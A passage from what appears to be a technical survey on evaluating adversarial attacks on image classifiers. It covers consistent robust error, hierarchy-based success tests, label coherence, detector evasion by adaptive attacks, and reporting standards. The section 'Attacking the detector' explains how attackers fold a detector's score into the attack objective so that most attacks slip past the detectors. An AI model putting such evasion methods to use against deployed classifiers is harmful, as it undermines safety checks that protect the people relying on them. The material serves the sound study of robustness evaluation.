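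In the two-pixel example from earlier, the model's score is x₁ − 3x₂. Suppose the true score is just x₁, so the first pixel alone determines the correct label. For the image (0.5, 0), the shortest unconstrained attack has length 0.158 and changes both pixels. A consistent attack can change only the second pixel, so it must raise that pixel by 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

For linear models and an L₂ budget, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

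ε‖w_⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|,

where w holds the model's weights and w_⊥ is the part of w at right angles to the true weights. If the model has learned the true direction perfectly, w_⊥ is zero and no consistent attack exists. A large enough unconstrained attack can still change the model's prediction, but only by changing the true label too. A standard test would count this as an error because it compares the prediction with the original label.

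Vilucchio and colleagues define three error rates, each no larger than the one before:

- The robust error is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget makes the prediction differ from the original label.
- The consistent robust error counts only changes that leave the true score the same.
- The consistent boundary error also requires the model to have been right before the attack.

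Requiring an attack to keep the score exactly fixed is stricter than requiring it to keep the label. For example, lowering x₁ from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the score but not the true label, so the attack is inconsistent. The error from label-preserving attacks is therefore at least the consistent robust error and at most the ordinary robust error.

Computing these rates requires the true score, which nobody knows for photographs. A consistent attack can also be implausible. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel is zero in all the training data, so raising it takes the image off the manifold.

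### A stricter test of success

Hu and colleagues generate adversarial images from text instructions, so there are no original images to compare them with. They also found the usual definition of success too generous, because it counts minor errors, such as when a classifier labels an image meant to show a great white shark as a tiger shark.

Their stricter test uses WordNet to group narrow classes under broader ones. For a picture of a canoe, the attack succeeds only if the predicted label is not a kind of boat. When they built the attack on one common network and averaged the results over six target models, their method succeeded 62.0% of the time with the original labels and 47.9% with the broader ones. An earlier method, SD-NAE, dropped from 47.4% to 31.8%, while another, VENOM, stayed at about 35%.

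The generator must also produce a similar, non-adversarial picture as evidence that it followed the instruction. The success rate covers only pairs in which the classifier recognises this second picture:

relative success = (pairs with a successful attack and a recognised partner) / (pairs with a recognised partner).

This prevents a poor generator from scoring well by producing pictures that no classifier would recognise. But the rate can be calculated from a small share of the images. For three-dimensional objects, the rate was 92.2%, even though the classifier recognised only 21.5% of the ordinary objects. The measure also doesn't require a person to confirm that the adversarial picture still shows a canoe.

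This test uses a label hierarchy but does not measure coherence, because the classifiers give only one label. A multi-label version could require both a serious error and a coherent set of labels.

### Four combinations

Coherence and likelihood under the data distribution can occur in any combination:

| | Likely input | Unlikely input |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent labels | An ordinary photograph of a dark motorbike, which the model labels "animal" and nothing else | An image of random noise, which the model labels "cat" and "animal" |
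| Incoherent labels | A clean photograph of a plant, for which the model gives the right species and the wrong family | A motorbike photograph with an unnatural noise pattern, which the model labels "cat" and "vehicle" |

The contradiction in the plant example is common even without an attack. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images often name a species correctly but get its broader groups wrong. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) attributes the problem in open-source models mainly to the language model's weak knowledge of taxonomies. These models answer in words instead of scoring every label, but the contradiction is the same.

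The constraint loss φ depends on the input only through the model's scores, so φ alone cannot separate the two columns of the table. It can still reveal an error, because if the class rules are true and the predicted labels break one, at least one label must be wrong or missing, whatever the data distribution. Scores near 0.5 also raise φ, so confirming such an error requires checking the predicted labels themselves.

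A low φ shows that the scores fit the rules, but the labels may still be wrong and the input may still be noise. A high φ is evidence of an unlikely input only if φ exceeds τ more often for unlikely inputs than for likely ones. If φ exceeded τ for 10% of each, a rejection would provide no evidence about whether the input was likely. The tests by Melacci and colleagues did not measure how often φ exceeds τ for unlikely inputs, because they did not separate attacked images that had left the distribution from those that had not. A high φ also does not show that anyone tampered with the image, because an ordinary mistake can break the same rule.

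### From 90% to 40%: an invented example

Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 images and applies four tests in turn. The numbers are invented.

| Requirement | Images left | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target label changes | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| The predicted labels are also coherent | 600 | 60% | 67% |
| The image also passes a density test | 450 | 45% | 75% |
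| People also confirm the original label | 400 | 40% | 89% |

The researcher could report a success rate of either 90% or 40% for the same attack. The 90% figure includes 300 images that a rule check could catch, 150 that fail the density test, and 50 whose original label people did not confirm.

The lower figure can understate the risk to a system with no rule check or density test, because incoherent and unlikely images can fool it too. To estimate that risk, the researcher would need to know how many of all 900 images kept their true label, but people judged only the last 450. The table also doesn't show how many of the 300 incoherent images would have passed the density test. The researcher should therefore apply each test to all 900 images and also report the combined result.

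The density test also rejects some clean images. If it rejects 5% of them, about 30 of the 600 coherent images would fail even if the attack did not change their density. So not all of the 150 failures are evidence that the attack produced unusual images.

### Attacking the detector

Most of these measures are formulas that an attacker can compute. An ordinary attack is designed only to fool the classifier, so any effect on a detector's score is accidental. An attacker who knows the detector can add its score to the attack's objective, as MKA does with φ.

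*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four simple detectors in this way, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. One detector, which used the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's features, had an AUC of 0.55% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore nearly always rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones, and every successful attack got past it. At least 98% of successful attacks got past each of the other three.

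Vashagh and Razavi-Far also built a stronger detector by training a second network on attacks that target both networks. The detector measures how much the second network supports the first one's answer. Under a direct attack on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 79%, but it missed 57% of successful attacks. In a separate comparison, removing the training against such attacks reduced the AUC from 82% to 1%.

The improvement did not carry over to every kind of attack. The second network had trained only on L∞ attacks, and an attack with an L₂ budget of 3.0 evaded it 96% of the time. A detector can therefore do well against an attack designed to evade it and still fail when the attacker uses a different norm.

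### What a full report should state

Reporting the false-alarm rate on clean images is essential, because a detector can catch every attack by rejecting every image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set their thresholds to reject about 5% of a separate set of clean images, and the rate on clean test images was between 5.1% and 5.6%. They also confirmed that every attacked image stayed within the budget and fooled the classifier, so weak attacks could not inflate the detection results.

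A full report should also include the following:

- It should state the norm, the budget, the starting images and what counts as success. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that attack success and accuracy under attack add up to 100% only if the model classified all the starting images correctly. If a system can reject inputs, the report should also state how it scores rejections.
- It should describe the reference model of the data, including its training data, distance measure and threshold. Ideally, the attack and the plausibility test should use different models.
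- It should give separate results for coherent labels, feasible inputs, likelihood, human realism and the true label, plus the share of inputs that meet all the relevant conditions.
- It should apply the same measures to clean inputs and to harmless changes, such as compression or random noise of the same size as the attack.
- For human studies, it should give the exact question, the number of participants (including those removed by checks), and the ratings for real images.
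- It should include attacks that target the detector's own score, with more than one norm where the attacker could choose between them.
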